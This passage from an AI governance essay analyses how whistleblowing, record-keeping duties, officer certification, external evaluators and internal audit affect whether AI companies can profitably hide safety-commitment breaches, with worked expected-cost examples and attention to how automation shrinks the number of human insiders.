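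Regulators may also investigate less when they expect whistleblowers to report problems. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* (Nan, Tang and Ye, 2025) models an auditor who checks a company and a regulator who may later discover that the auditor missed something. A whistleblower's report makes the regulator investigate harder, which gives the auditor more reason to be careful. But if employees are known to report readily, the regulator takes their silence as a good sign and investigates less when no one reports, so the auditor has less reason to be careful.

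According to a summary by HKUST (2025), where Tang works, encouraging whistleblowing can make audits worse when the regulator is strongly motivated and the auditor is not, for instance because auditors face little legal liability. *Online Supplemental Materials to Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* adds that companies may also misreport more under similar conditions.

Suppose a regulator investigates 30% of companies when it receives no reports from employees. A new programme then leads employees to report 40% of guilty companies. The regulator investigates 60% of the companies they report, but only 5% of the others. A guilty company's chance of being investigated is now 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5%, or 27%, down from 30%. If the regulator still investigated 30% of unreported companies, the chance would be 42%.

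This is probably not a serious problem for AI yet, because regulators do too little checking for whistleblowers to replace much of it. It could become serious in the EU, where the Commission has strong powers and companies may hire outside reviewers who lose little by missing a breach. Regulators can avoid the problem by continuing to inspect companies at random. *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy* models a related limit in courts, where a whistleblower can tell a higher court that a lower court has disobeyed it. In the model, whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and beyond a certain point more of it reduces compliance.

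### When AI systems do more of the research

The main example assumes that 40 people would normally know about a breach. As AI systems take over more of the research, the same project may need only ten people, or five. If fewer than 17 people know, the breach in the example leaves the company better off even if C is zero, so the company doesn't have to hide anything.

With only five people, each person's chance of disclosing the breach would have to rise from 3% to about 10% to compensate, or the loss from exposure would have to rise from $500 million to about $1.4 billion. Making insiders more believable would not be enough by itself, because the expected cost would be only about $71 million even if outsiders believed every disclosure.

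Automation may also reduce the secrecy tax. Assange's argument depends on people needing to talk to each other to think well as a group. If thousands of copies of an AI model do the research and share everything among themselves, a company can keep most of its human staff uninformed and lose very little. AI systems may also report faults directly to a manager, who can then decide whether to tell anyone else. Nan and Zheng's model would fit such a company better than it fits today's companies.

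AI systems could also make breaches easier to expose. They can record everything they do, so one person with access to the logs might be able to prove a breach that once required a dozen witnesses. A company could instruct its AI systems to report any missed test to the board. But the few people running the project might control both the logs and the instructions. The fewer employees there are, the more it matters whether someone outside the project can see the records.

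### Measures that make hiding harder

Many proposals to strengthen the threat would make insiders more willing to speak. This works well when many people know about a breach, but less well once a company has hidden it. If better protection doubled each person's chance of speaking from 3% to 6%, the expected cost of a secret breach known to five people would rise from $35 million to about $67 million. The breach would still be profitable if C, the cost of hiding it, were below about $33 million. A good measure should therefore make breaches more expensive to hide as well as more likely to be exposed.

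| Measure | Does it make exposure more likely? | Does it make hiding more expensive? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to test and keep records | Yes, by creating evidence | Yes, because the company has to falsify or destroy records | Staff run a weak test and tick the box |
| Named officers certify compliance | Somewhat | Yes, because an officer has to risk signing a false statement | Officers avoid learning the facts |
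| External evaluators with employee-like access | Yes | Yes, because the company has to deceive them too | Evaluators want to keep their client |
| Internal audit | Yes, if the board acts on it | Yes, because the company has to keep the auditors away | Senior managers control the auditors |
| Protected confidential reporting | Yes | No, and it may encourage hiding | The people who would report don't know enough |
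| Published whistleblowing policies | Slightly | No | The policy doesn't work in practice |

A duty to test and keep records makes it harder for a company to avoid knowing about a danger. It can also increase the number of people who know about a breach. If running and recording a test properly takes 17 people, the company can't skip it without all 17 finding out, which in the example is just enough to make the breach unprofitable. California's duty to keep unredacted documents is much weaker than a duty to test and keep records. However, a company can meet a duty to test with a feeble test. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking exercises. They suggest that companies replace optional wording with rules that specify what will happen under which conditions, and that reviewers turn each promise into controls they can check one by one.

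Certification would require a named officer to sign a statement that the company had kept its commitments. American law already requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports. An officer who risks a personal penalty will want written assurances from subordinates, which spreads knowledge of any breach and leaves more evidence. But an officer who makes sure that nobody reports problems can still sign in good faith. The statement should therefore list the tests that the officer has checked, so that an officer who signs without checking them would be lying.

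External evaluators add witnesses whom the company can't promote or dismiss. To see anything like what an employee sees, they would need the company's own reports and also what Homewood and colleagues call operational and technical information, such as staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. Suppose evaluators inspect a quarter of all projects at random, find a hidden breach 80% of the time, and convince outsiders 90% of the time. Together with the five insiders, they would raise the expected cost of a secret breach to about $119 million, so the breach would not pay even if hiding it were free. They would also restore some of the oversight that honest projects lose when a company closes them off.

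Much depends on who pays the evaluators. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers want to keep large clients and may therefore be too generous. The right expertise is also scarce. Accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while firms that evaluate AI models know the technology but have little experience of compliance reviews, so the two might work best together. Giving reviewers more access also creates more opportunities for theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

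A company can get some of the same benefits from an internal audit team that reports to the board rather than to senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that such a team could attend meetings, interview staff and check whether the company follows its safety framework. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers without any confidential information leaving the company. The drawbacks Schuett describes include extra friction, a shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI, and the risk that senior managers informally take control. Such interference seems to be common. KKC's *Whistleblower Awards for Auditors are Key to Meeting OECD Guidelines* (2024) cites a 2015 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors in which 49% of chief audit executives said that someone had told them not to audit high-risk areas. KKC, a law firm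 that represents whistleblowers, has an interest in showing that internal checks fail, but even a much lower figure would be a good reason not to rely on internal audit alone.

Confidential reporting and published policies do little to stop a company from hiding a breach, but they help evaluators and auditors, who depend on staff to tell them where to look. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from Karl Koch's organisation AIWI, compared six AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. None had published results, such as how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. In AIWI's interviews, many insiders did not know or understand their company's system, and one former insider said managers would automatically hear about anyone who took training on it.

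Publishing a policy lets outsiders criticise it and lets employees compare companies before they join. AIWI accepts that publishing a policy doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI had the only public policy, but this did not prevent the dispute over its dismissals in October. AIWI also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't treat many internal reports as a sign of failure.

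A clear rule on what staff may tell an outside evaluator is the most useful thing a policy could contain. Without one, employees who answer an evaluator's questions can't be sure of keeping their jobs, and an evaluator who otherwise has the same access as an employee can't talk freely with staff.
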